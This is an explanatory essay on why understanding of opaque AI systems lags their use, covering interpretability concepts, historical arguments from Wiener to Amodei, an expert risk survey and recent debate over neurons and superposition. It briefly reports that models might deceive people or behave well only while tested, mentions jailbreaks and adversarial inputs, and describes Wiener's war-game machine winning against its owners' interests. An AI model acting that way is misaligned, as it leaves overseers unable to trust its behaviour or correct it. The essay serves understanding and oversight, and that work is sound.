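# Why understanding of AI systems may lag behind their use, and how blind reliance on opaque models can do harm

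## What makes an AI system opaque, and what it would mean to understand one

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives a procedure from examples, without a programmer writing it. Spam filters, credit models, diagnostic tools and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way. Many of these systems are opaque, meaning that people can observe their inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. People usually call such a system a black box.

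Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, lists several practical problems with opacity: people hesitate to hand control to a machine they cannot follow, engineers struggle to repair it, and regulators cannot tell whether it treats people's data fairly. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) argues that the abilities of AI systems are growing faster than the science that would explain them, even as societies come to depend on these systems. How serious this is depends on what "opaque" and "understand" mean, and each word has several meanings.

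### Written rules and learned weights

Suppose a lender scores applications by a rule that somebody wrote. A missed payment counts 2 points, less than a year in the current job counts 1, and debt above 40% of income counts 1. The lender refuses any application that scores 3 or more. An applicant with a missed payment and high debt scores 2 + 1 = 3, so she is refused. She can see why, and she can see that if she brought her debt down to 40% of her income, she would score 2 and the lender would accept her.

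Three yes-or-no questions allow only eight kinds of applicant, so anyone can check them all by hand. Doing so shows that the lender refuses exactly those people who have missed a payment and also have a new job, large debts or both. Someone who has never missed a payment always gets the loan, even with a new job and large debts. A critic of this policy can point to the line they think is wrong.

Scores of this general kind are in use. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, and gave interpretability as a reason.

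A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns every negative sum into zero. With inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … and weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*), where *b* is another adjustable constant. This number then goes to neurons in the next layer. Connecting every neuron in one layer of 1,000 to every neuron in the next layer of 1,000 takes a million weights.

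Those weights usually start at random values. The developer runs past applications through the network and compares each output with what happened to the loan. For each weight, a program then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and it shifts the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this with more batches of applications until the outputs score well, ideally on applications that were not used in training. Developers choose the network's layout, the learning method and the data. But as Zednik points out, they do not normally choose the final weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves the problem. This also makes the method attractive, because training often finds subtle solutions that no programmer would have thought of.

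The owner of the finished network can look at every number in it, but this does not help much. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, imagines finding the value 0.42 at neuron 456 and observes that it means nothing by itself. A refused applicant could check every step of the arithmetic from her file to the refusal and learn that the total fell on the wrong side of a threshold, but she still could not say which facts about her led to that result.

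She could run the network again with a lower debt and see whether the answer changes. That might settle her own case, but it would tell her little about the next applicant's. Trial and error also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Eight trials cover every possible case for the written score, while a model with forty yes-or-no inputs has about a trillion possible applicants.

Work from late 2026 shows that a network's behaviour can now sometimes be read from its weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, had OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra write the 20,486 weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Two AI models, working separately and without running the network, then turned those weights back into ordinary code, and both versions chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions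 that the team tested. But Astra had decided what each unit of this network was for before setting the weights, and only 815 of them were nonzero. When the team trained networks on three new games in the ordinary way, Astra could work out from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked.

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found a similar boundary on a wider set of tasks, again with small networks. Astra passed all 448 test cases in which the weights alone determined the answer. Of its 243 failures, 241 were on networks trained on data. A later version of Astra did far better on a sample of the hardest tasks, so the boundary is not fixed. But no one can yet read a trained network with a million weights the way one can read the loan score.

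### Where opacity comes from

Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that matter for explaining what it does. The same loan-scoring system can therefore be transparent to the lender and opaque to the applicant.

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, named three sources of opacity. One is secrecy. If the lender keeps the points table to itself, outsiders cannot see how even a three-line rule works. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity completely, but companies do not seem to be moving towards it. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford index of AI developers, built on 100 indicators of openness, on which the average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

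Opacity can also come from a lack of expertise. The lender might publish its rule as computer code, which most applicants cannot read. Applicants could understand the rule by learning to read code or by asking someone who can to explain it.

The last source of opacity Burrell identifies is the nature of learned models, which rem2ains a problem even when the lender publishes everything and the reader is an expert. Training adjusts a vast number of parameters together to reduce an error, and nothing in that process favours the short chains of meaningful steps that people use to reason.

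Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build on Burrell and ask whether anyone could understand how an opaque system works. Some systems are opaque only in practice. A competent engineer could trace the connections given enough time, but there are too many of them, and a developer who retrains the model every few weeks will replace it before the engineer finishes. Other systems, they argue, are opaque in principle, because their parts have no meaning that a person could identify. It is hard to know which systems are opaque in principle, because a failed attempt to interpret one may only show that nobody has the right tool.

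Learning from data is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity, which depends more on a model's form than on its origin. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes climate models that people wrote by hand, joining separate models of ocean, ice, cloud and vegetation with fixes that work but have no principled basis. After enough of these fixes, nobody can say exactly what procedure the whole program carries out. Conversely, the points in the loan score could have been learned from old loans, and the score would be just as easy to read.

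### Models people can follow, and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model is one simple enough in form for a person to follow how it turns an input into an output. Lipton divides this into three properties. Simulatability means that a person can step through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, weight and step has a meaning of its own. Algorithmic transparency means that there are guarantees about the training procedure, such as a proof that it always arrives at the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three properties, with a slightly different reading of the last.

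The loan score passes the first two tests easily because it is small. Lipton points out that size can make even the kinds of model with a reputation for clarity hard to understand. A weighted sum of thousands of factors, or a decision tree with hundreds of branches, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also accounts for old age or a weak immune system.

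A post hoc explanation is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It might be a heat map over an image, a list of the factors that seem to have counted most, or a sentence in English. This approach appeals to developers because they can keep the opaque model and whatever accuracy it has. But Lipton stresses that a method tuned to satisfy people may produce accounts that are plausible and wrong. For example, a text generator trained on thousands of letters from loan officers could produce a letter that attributes a refusal to the applicant's debts when the real reason was her postcode, and she could not tell this from the wording. Human institutions can also give misleading explanations, such as the admissions decisions Lipton mentions that cite "leadership" and conceal racial discrimination.

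### Four things people call understanding

Someone who complains that nobody understands a model may mean any of four things, and it is possible to have one without the others.

Developers generally know the data, objective and method used to train a model, but they can still be unsure what the training will produce. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) compares training to natural complex systems such as the weather, in which small initial differences can grow. The result depends on the initial weights and the particular data in ways that are hard to anticipate.

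**Predicting what it will do.** A bank can run its network on 100,000 old applications and learn how often it errs, and for which applicants, without examining how it works inside. Those error rates are a reliable guide only while new applications resemble the old ones. Demichelis recalls an image classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them, because the wolves in its training photographs all stood in snow. It would still score well on similar photographs, but it could mistake a dog in the snow for a wolf.

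An explanation of why one applicant was refused a loan may be sound for her and useless for her neighbour, so researchers separate local explanations of single cases from global ones that describe the whole model. With the loan score, the same table explains one refusal and all the others. With a neural network, an explanation of one output can be a poor guide to the rest of the model. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel of an image may yield a very different heat map.

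**Knowing the internal mechanism** of a network is different from being able to predict its output, as an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues, recounted by Zednik, shows. They studied networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. One method works out the inner bracket first, so the running result after the 3 is −1. Another drops the brackets and flips signs where needed, so the running result at that point is 6. Both methods end at −1, so you can't tell from the final answer which one a network follows. The researchers trained a second, smaller network to read the running result from the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the sign-flipping method better.

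Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a trained neural network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes the goal as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a more practical test, by which someone understands a network's mechanisms if they can use that knowledge to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to control or improve it. Researchers hope such knowledge will support reliable predictions in situations where a system has no track record. The work is slow, partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This may be due to superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

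### Who needs which

Developers need the most understanding. To fix a loan model that gives lower scores to people born abroad, they have to know what data went into it and which internal quantities encode that association, and they have to predict how a change will affect everyone else.

Users mainly need prediction. In Zednik's example, a bank employee who receives the output 0.794 must know that this means a high risk. She should also know for which applicants the figure is unreliable, but knowing how the system computed it is of little use to her. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), drawing on an engineering standard, adds that users want an answer to "why did you do that?", meaning an explanation of one output.

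The person affected by the decision also needs that explanation, and needs it to be true. The refused applicant should be able to learn from it what counted against her and what would change the decision. Lipton adds that it must be possible to disprove the reasons and to have the decision changed if they are false, a condition that a merely soothing explanation would fail.

Regulators have to judge the model's effects on everyone it affects. They need to know how the developer trained and tested it, how its errors fall on different groups, and whether a foreign birthplace raises the score. They can learn much of this by comparing the model's outputs with real-world data. If tests don't show what causes a disparity, they may also need to understand the model's mechanism. Regulators' needs can also conflict with other people's. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality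 an auditor requires may undermine the simplicity a user wants.

Current transparency practices serve developers best. Smith and colleagues surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it and 56 who work on policy. Among the builders, 53% said these practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users. The groups are small, and the team found most of the policy people through acquaintances, but the gap is wide. An indication of how confident a system is in its answer was among the things users most wanted and least often found. This would help users predict how likely an answer is to be wrong, and developers can check it against the system's actual error rate without examining the network's internals.

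## The argument that use will outrun understanding

People expected learning machines to be hard to understand before anyone had built a useful one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that engineers might make a simple "child machine" and teach it with rewards and punishments, instead of programming an adult mind. He wrote that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Programmers doing ordinary calculations try to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, but Turing thought the teacher of a learning machine would mostly have to work without one, and he did not seem troubled by this.

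Since 1960, several writers have argued that society will come to depend on machines before it understands them, and that people will suffer as a result. They disagree about where the danger lies, so their arguments depend on different assumptions.

### Too fast to judge, too large to follow

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960) that people could come to understand a machine too late for the understanding to be of use. He granted that they might sooner or later understand any machine they could build, but this could take longer than the machine takes to act. He gave the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

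Wiener also imagined a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. Because it learns to win by the rules of the game, it may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival, if those rules leave out something the country cares about. He compared its owner to the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water, cannot stop it and nearly drowns. He concluded that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want.

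Four months later *Science* published a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was among the first to learn from experience. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will of its own and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intention the machine seems to have is either the programmer's own or derived from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer set.

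Samuel may be right that machines have no will, but Wiener's point about time does not depend on their having one. A programmer may be unable to foresee a result even when it follows strictly from what he put in. Samuel himself reported in 1959 that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of play, to beat its programmer at checkers. The programmer could not have worked out its moves in advance, or he could have played them himself.

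Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, showed that the argument also applies to programs that do not learn. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he described large programs that teams had written by hand over many years. Many of the programmers had since left, and nobody who remained could say what criteria the programs used to reach their decisions. Organisations could no longer manage without these programs, and Weizenbaum concluded that the systems could only grow, because any substantial change might break the whole program.

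A 2012 software failure at the Royal Bank of Scotland fits his description. Jonathan Zittrain recounts in *Intellectual Debt* (2022) that a routine update to the bank's transaction software left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments. One man spent a weekend in jail because he could not pay his bail. The bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong and reconstruct its records. Engineers call the underlying problem technical debt, which builds up when hasty changes save time now but make a system harder to understand and repair later.

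### Intellectual debt

In 2019 Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, introduced the term "intellectual debt" for the related habit of relying on answers that work without knowing why. His example is the drug industry. Companies test new substances on mice, take the promising ones into human trials and win approval if the trials go well, without having to explain how the drug works. According to its leaflet, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, works by an unknown mechanism.

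Aspirin's discovery dates from 1897, and Zittrain puts the explanation of how it works at 1995. One could argue for an earlier date, because the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, substances that promote pain and inflammation. On either date, people took the drug for more than seventy years before anyone could explain it. They were right to take it, and Zittrain agrees. He thinks that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism is unknown. His objection is to the scale of the borrowing, now that machine learning has brought the same method to so many other fields, and to the fact that nobody keeps track of the debts. (His remedy is a public "balance sheet" of them.)

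He gives three reasons to worry. The first is that someone who does not know why a system works cannot tell where it will stop working. Students at MIT made changes to a cat photograph that people could not see, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. They then painted a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier identified as a rifle from every angle. Researchers have fooled systems that classify skin lesions in a similar way. A system's good record does not protect it, because an attacker looks for inputs that would never turn up in normal use. These examples show that hidden failures exist, but they are little evidence of how often an ordinary user will run into one, since people searched for them deliberately.

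Zittrain also worries about how poorly understood systems interact. A doctor with 10 unexplained drugs has 45 pairs to test for bad interactions. With 20 drugs there are 190 pairs, and more than a million combinations if a patient may take any number of them together. A doctor who knew how each drug worked could rule out many of these without a trial. Zittrain expects the same trouble from AI systems that use one another's outputs, and he fears that no single owner will be responsible for it.

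His example comes from Amazon. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest new copy of an unremarkable book about flies was on offer for more than $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Since 0.9983 × 1.27059 is about 1.268, both prices rose by some 27% a day. At that rate a $50 book passes $1.7 million in 44 days. But neither rule was opaque, and anyone who saw both could have found the fault by multiplying the two percentages. The case is therefore good evidence that harmless systems can go wrong in combination, but weaker evidence that the cure is to understand each one.

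Lastly, Zittrain worries that scientists will lose interest in theory. Companies hold much of the data and may be content with answers alone. If they keep those answers private, academics who might have explained them will never see them, and funding that rewards answers can also draw academics away from explanation. He supports this forecast mainly with the misgivings of one protein-folding researcher, who said that his field gave large data sets far more prestige than new ideas. Aspirin is evidence against it, because the drug gave scientists something to explain, and the explanation has since suggested new ways to look for painkillers.

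### Amodei's race

Zittrain thought the debt might be repaid late or never. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave it a deadline, describing "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He meant mechanistic interpretability, which he expected to yield a reliable way of diagnosing problems in even very advanced models within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. On these figures the diagnostic tools would come three to nine years after the systems for which they were most needed, although Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

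Amodei wants to look inside models because their behaviour can mislead. Developers test models by talking to them, but a model's answers are poor evidence of whether it deceives people. He compares this method to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Developers also discover a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks a model into giving forbidden help, only when somebody tries it and it works. He thinks they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see what a model knows.

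He argues that even partial progress in interpretability before powerful systems arrive would reduce the danger, because each advance makes some faults easier to find. To gain time, he favours export controls on chips and requiring companies to disclose their safety practices.

Amodei's argument deserves some caution because he runs Anthropic, which builds the systems he is worried about and, he writes, hopes to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. He also calls the progress of AI inexorable, a view that suits a developer, and he asserts it more than he argues for it. Models have become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences in ways that people struggle to follow, but he reports that interpretability research has begun to make sense of the patterns the models find. This evidence bears on Zittrain's worry about science and makes Amodei's own case less gloomy.

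### The argument in four premises

Put together, these writers' claims make an argument with four premises:

1. Explaining a learned model takes longer than building it.
2. Adoption does not wait for explanation.
3. Testing a model's outputs cannot fully stand in for understanding it.
4. Users and overseers do not reliably catch its errors.

The conclusion is that widely used opaque systems will do harm that understanding would have prevented, shortened or revealed.

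The example of a bank that uses a neural network to decide on loans shows how the premises work together. Suppose the network has learned to give lower scores to people who have recently moved, because in the old data they often failed to repay. Then a new housing district opens, full of reliable borrowers who have all recently moved. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained and tested on and those it is used on. The network wrongly rejects the new residents, and nothing prevents or corrects the error. The engineers could not explain the network as soon as they had trained it, so they did not see the rule and correct it. The bank did not wait for an explanation before using the network. Its tests included no one like the new residents, so they did not expose the error, and no loan officer noticed the odd refusals and reversed them.

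Turing's remark supplies only the first part of premise 1, that the teacher does not know what is going on inside the machine. He said nothing about how long it would take to find out, and he drew no conclusion about harm. Zittrain and Amodei rely on the premise as stated. Wiener instead compares the time people take to understand a machine with the time the machine takes to act. A trading program that its owners understood completely could still lose their money before they could switch it off. Weizenbaum's programs were not produced by machine learning, so his argument needs only the broader claim that an organisation can lose its understanding of a system faster than it can regain that understanding.

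If premise 1 were false and researchers could explain each new model within days of its training, opacity would do harm only during those days. Someone would still have to read the explanation and act on it.

Every writer after Turing relies on premise 2. Weizenbaum held that organisations had already become dependent, and Zittrain finds it "near-irresistible" to use answers that work. But Amodei gives evidence against the premise when he notes that many financial and safety-critical businesses do not use opaque AI, because a few mistakes could do serious damage and nobody can set firm limits on what a model will do. The law also requires an explanation for mortgage decisions. If all of society avoided opaque models for such reasons, it would miss some of their benefits but also avoid their errors. The premise therefore holds in some industries and not in others, so the argument has to be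 made separately for each.

The argument depends most on premise 3. Without it, a thoroughly tested black box would be as safe as a model that people understood, and the right response to an accident would be more testing. Medicine comes close to working that way. Zittrain defends the premise by pointing to rare and hostile inputs, and Amodei to models that might behave well only while being tested. These reasons apply to different systems. A program that reads X-rays has no motive to deceive anyone, but it may well be given images from an unfamiliar kind of scanner. Wiener's own reason is that nobody can rehearse a real war. Turing gives the other side some support, since he thought a teacher could partly predict what the pupil would do.

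Amodei says little about premise 4, because he wants developers to find the faults before release. The other writers depend on it more. Zittrain expects institutions to dismiss the human judges who could have checked a machine's answers, and Weizenbaum's users could not see the criteria they would have needed to question. Wiener argues that even attentive people fail, because they are too slow. If the premise were false, models would still make mistakes, but people would correct them in time, and the burden would be the work of checking. Where premises 3 and 4 both hold, the result is blind reliance, which means that people act on a system's outputs with no independent way to tell when they are wrong.

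The conclusion is only that some avoidable harm will occur, which is compatible with the systems doing far more good than harm, as aspirin did. A case of harm supports the argument only if understanding the model would have made a difference. If an opaque model injures someone because its data were bad or its owner ignored a known fault, an account of its inner workings might not have prevented the injury.

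### How specialists rank the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI, including "lack of transparency or interpretability". They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The experts rated how much harm each risk they claimed to know about was likely to do over the next five years. Each expert could also pick, from the whole list, the three risks that worried them most.

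The experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Weapons and cyberattacks were also the risk that respondents most often named among their three main worries, at 26.8%. Lack of interpretability was not in the top five on either measure. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely reason, because 163 of the experts claimed expertise in interpretability, more than for any other risk.

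They did not dismiss it either. Even assuming that governments and companies make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the dangers, the panel gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. This figure is better read as a sign of concern than as a forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a proven record do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their peers.

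The written comments help to explain the ranking. One expert did not think that a lack of transparency was a meaningful risk "in itself", because its bad effects already appeared elsewhere on the list. Another put it among the top three concerns, arguing that models are often right for the wrong reasons and that nobody can tell whether they are lying. Both treat opacity as something that lets other faults go undetected, and they could agree on all the facts while differing on whether to count it as a separate risk. Measuring how much opacity matters would require estimating how far the other 23 risks would fall if people could understand the models. The study did not examine which remedies would work.

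Its results bear more directly on some of the premises. Competitive dynamics, defined as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The panel therefore took very seriously the possibility that people will adopt AI systems before they understand them. Overreliance, the risk closest to premise 4, ranked eighth among the experts' main worries but only twentieth for severity. One expert, worried about millions of AI agents acting together, expected people to depend on them too heavily to "just turn it off" and diagnose the problem. Weizenbaum wrote something similar about the programs of the 1970s.

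Specialists can also blame opacity too quickly. One wrote that black boxes had already caused deaths, citing the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max jets. The software involved was not a learned model. Boeing's engineers wrote it to push the nose down because the larger engines they had fitted tended to push the nose up. The software could act on false readings from a sensor. Zittrain discusses the same crashes as a case of technical debt.

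## Why understanding takes longer than building

Premise 1 is that explaining a learned model takes longer than building it. Nobody can measure the delay for a large modern model, because nobody has fully explained one. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers published in 2014. They estimated that a few good graphics processors could train it within a week. Twelve years later, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a version he had retrained with an improved design was the first non-trivial neural network he felt he mostly understood. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had been studying InceptionV1 since at least 2019.

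The delay came partly from the difficulty of the problem and partly from how few people worked on it in those years. Some causes of the delay look easier to remove than others.

### What training rewards

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Each prediction receives a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Researchers call the average penalty the loss, and training adjusts the model's weights to lower it.

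This formula does not depend on how the model arrived at *p*. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if a person could follow only one of them, so training does not favour the readable one. A developer could instead minimise *L* + λ*C*, where *L* is the loss, *C* measures how tangled the network is and λ sets the weight of *C*. But someone would first have to find a *C* that matches what people can follow, and a large λ may reduce accuracy.

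Training can still produce readable networks by accident. When Cammarata and others first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata later retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He then found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

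Improvements in a model's abilities can also happen to make it harder to understand. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves people less of it to read.

### Size and superposition

The largest model in Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google lets anyone download, has about 27 billion weights. A person who looked at one weight every second, day and night, would need more than 850 years to see them all.

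Size alone does not make a system impossible to understand. Engineers understand a modern processor, which has tens of billions of transistors, because they built it from blocks whose functions they had specified. Nobody specified the blocks of a trained network, so researchers have to find them.

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron, though it looked like the obvious candidate, is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

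Superposition became the leading explanation. Suppose a network has to track three concepts (cars, cats and bridges) with only two neurons. It can represent a car by the pair of activities (1, 0), a cat by (−0.5, 0.87) and a bridge by (−0.5, −0.87). Drawn as arrows, these pairs point 120 degrees apart. To test for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's pair, adds the two products and treats a negative result as zero. When only a car is present, the car test gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The cat and bridge tests both give −0.5, which counts as zero.

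Three concepts therefore fit into two neurons without error, as long as only one appears at a time. If a car and a cat appear together, the activities add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the test for each gives only about 0.5. This matters little if the two rarely appear together. Thousands of neurons can hold far more arrows than there are neurons, all so close to perpendicular that they interfere very little.

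This arrangement makes neurons hard to interpret one by one. The first neuron in the example becomes more active for cars and less active for both cats and bridges, so its activity has no single meaning. Anthropic tried to undo the overlap in a small language model by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of many neurons as a sum of a few features from a long list. Eight months later, Anthropic (2024) reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger commercial model.

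Amodei wrote in his 2025 essay that his company had found more than 30 million features in that model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. On those numbers, the search had found roughly 3% of them. The billion is an estimate, and nobody has an independent way to count the concepts in a network.

Even with a complete list of a model's features, researchers would still have to explain how those features connect. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that features must pass information through a channel with fewer dimensions than there are features, so the connections overlap as well. Two features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that does nothing useful. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic researchers found that many of the connections in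 the model's weights went unused across millions of tokens.

### The dispute over neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata, who had helped establish the older view, now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, he found that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

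Cammarata also went back to a group of neurons that had introduced many researchers to superposition. The network seemed to store information about cars in unrelated neurons that detect dogs, so that later neurons could recover it. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

His retrained versions of InceptionV1 vary in size by a factor of 300, so they provide a better test of whether networks overlap unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixtures of unrelated concepts. In larger versions, these categories split into particular kinds of car. This is good evidence about one image classifier, but a language model has to store far more, and more varied, information.

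For language models, Cammarata offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model. He treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two.

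*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical follow-up that Cammarata co-wrote, studied a newer Qwen model of a type called a mixture of experts. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts at every step, the loss rose by only 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, this would lower the probability it typically gives to the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of what the experts contribute therefore comes from a small share of their neurons at any one time.

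The team then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and tested whether another model could use the descriptions to predict the neurons' behaviour. That model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Distinguishing them from random text is fairly easy, since even the vague description "American places" would pick out most passages about Colorado.

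A harder test replaced a neuron's real activity with activity simulated from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most such a repair could achieve. The descriptions are clearly informative but leave out a good deal.

Two weeks later, Anthropic published independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

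Shone and Dunlap also found that models spread individual facts over many neurons, and that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them. But these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a person can still make sense of them.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by an unnamed group, examined how many neurons someone would have to read, rather than how readable each one is. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to hold the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models tested,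 from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3 but only from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite.

A person who spent one minute on each of 286,000 neurons would need almost 600 eight-hour days to account for a single token. Narrow questions would take less work, because the count covers everything that goes into the model's predictions. inneratom-ai credits Transluce, a research lab, with showing in 2025 that small circuits of neurons can faithfully reproduce what a model does in particular cases.

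The group also found that Tigges and colleagues' result depends on which neurons are counted. Their model has one expert that processes every token, and they left it untouched. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, compared with the 7.8% they reported. A better way of choosing which neurons to keep lowers the figure to 12%.

These findings are compatible, since most neurons may have a function we can describe while there may still be too many of them for anyone to follow. If Goodfire and Anthropic's researchers are right, superposition explains less of the delay in understanding than most people in the field believed, and the size of the models explains more. That would be good news, because a machine can work through a long list of parts if each one is readable by itself and doesn't have to be untangled from the others first.

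It is uncertain how far the results generalise. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that this depends entirely on the texts used to test the neurons. The author would like to see tests on gibberish, on patterns new to the model and on malicious prompts, because people most want explanations of what a model does in unfamiliar situations. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs.

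Other specialists doubt that the findings change much, according to the summary of the MIT Technology Review article. Christopher Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a major change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. It is unclear what this is a percentage of, but it is a useful reminder that a labelled neuron is only a small part of an explanation.

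Understanding also takes longer because explanations need checking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that many interpretability methods give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have not yet learned anything. The title refers to an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is, which is sensible but takes time.

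### Explanations that are hard to compute

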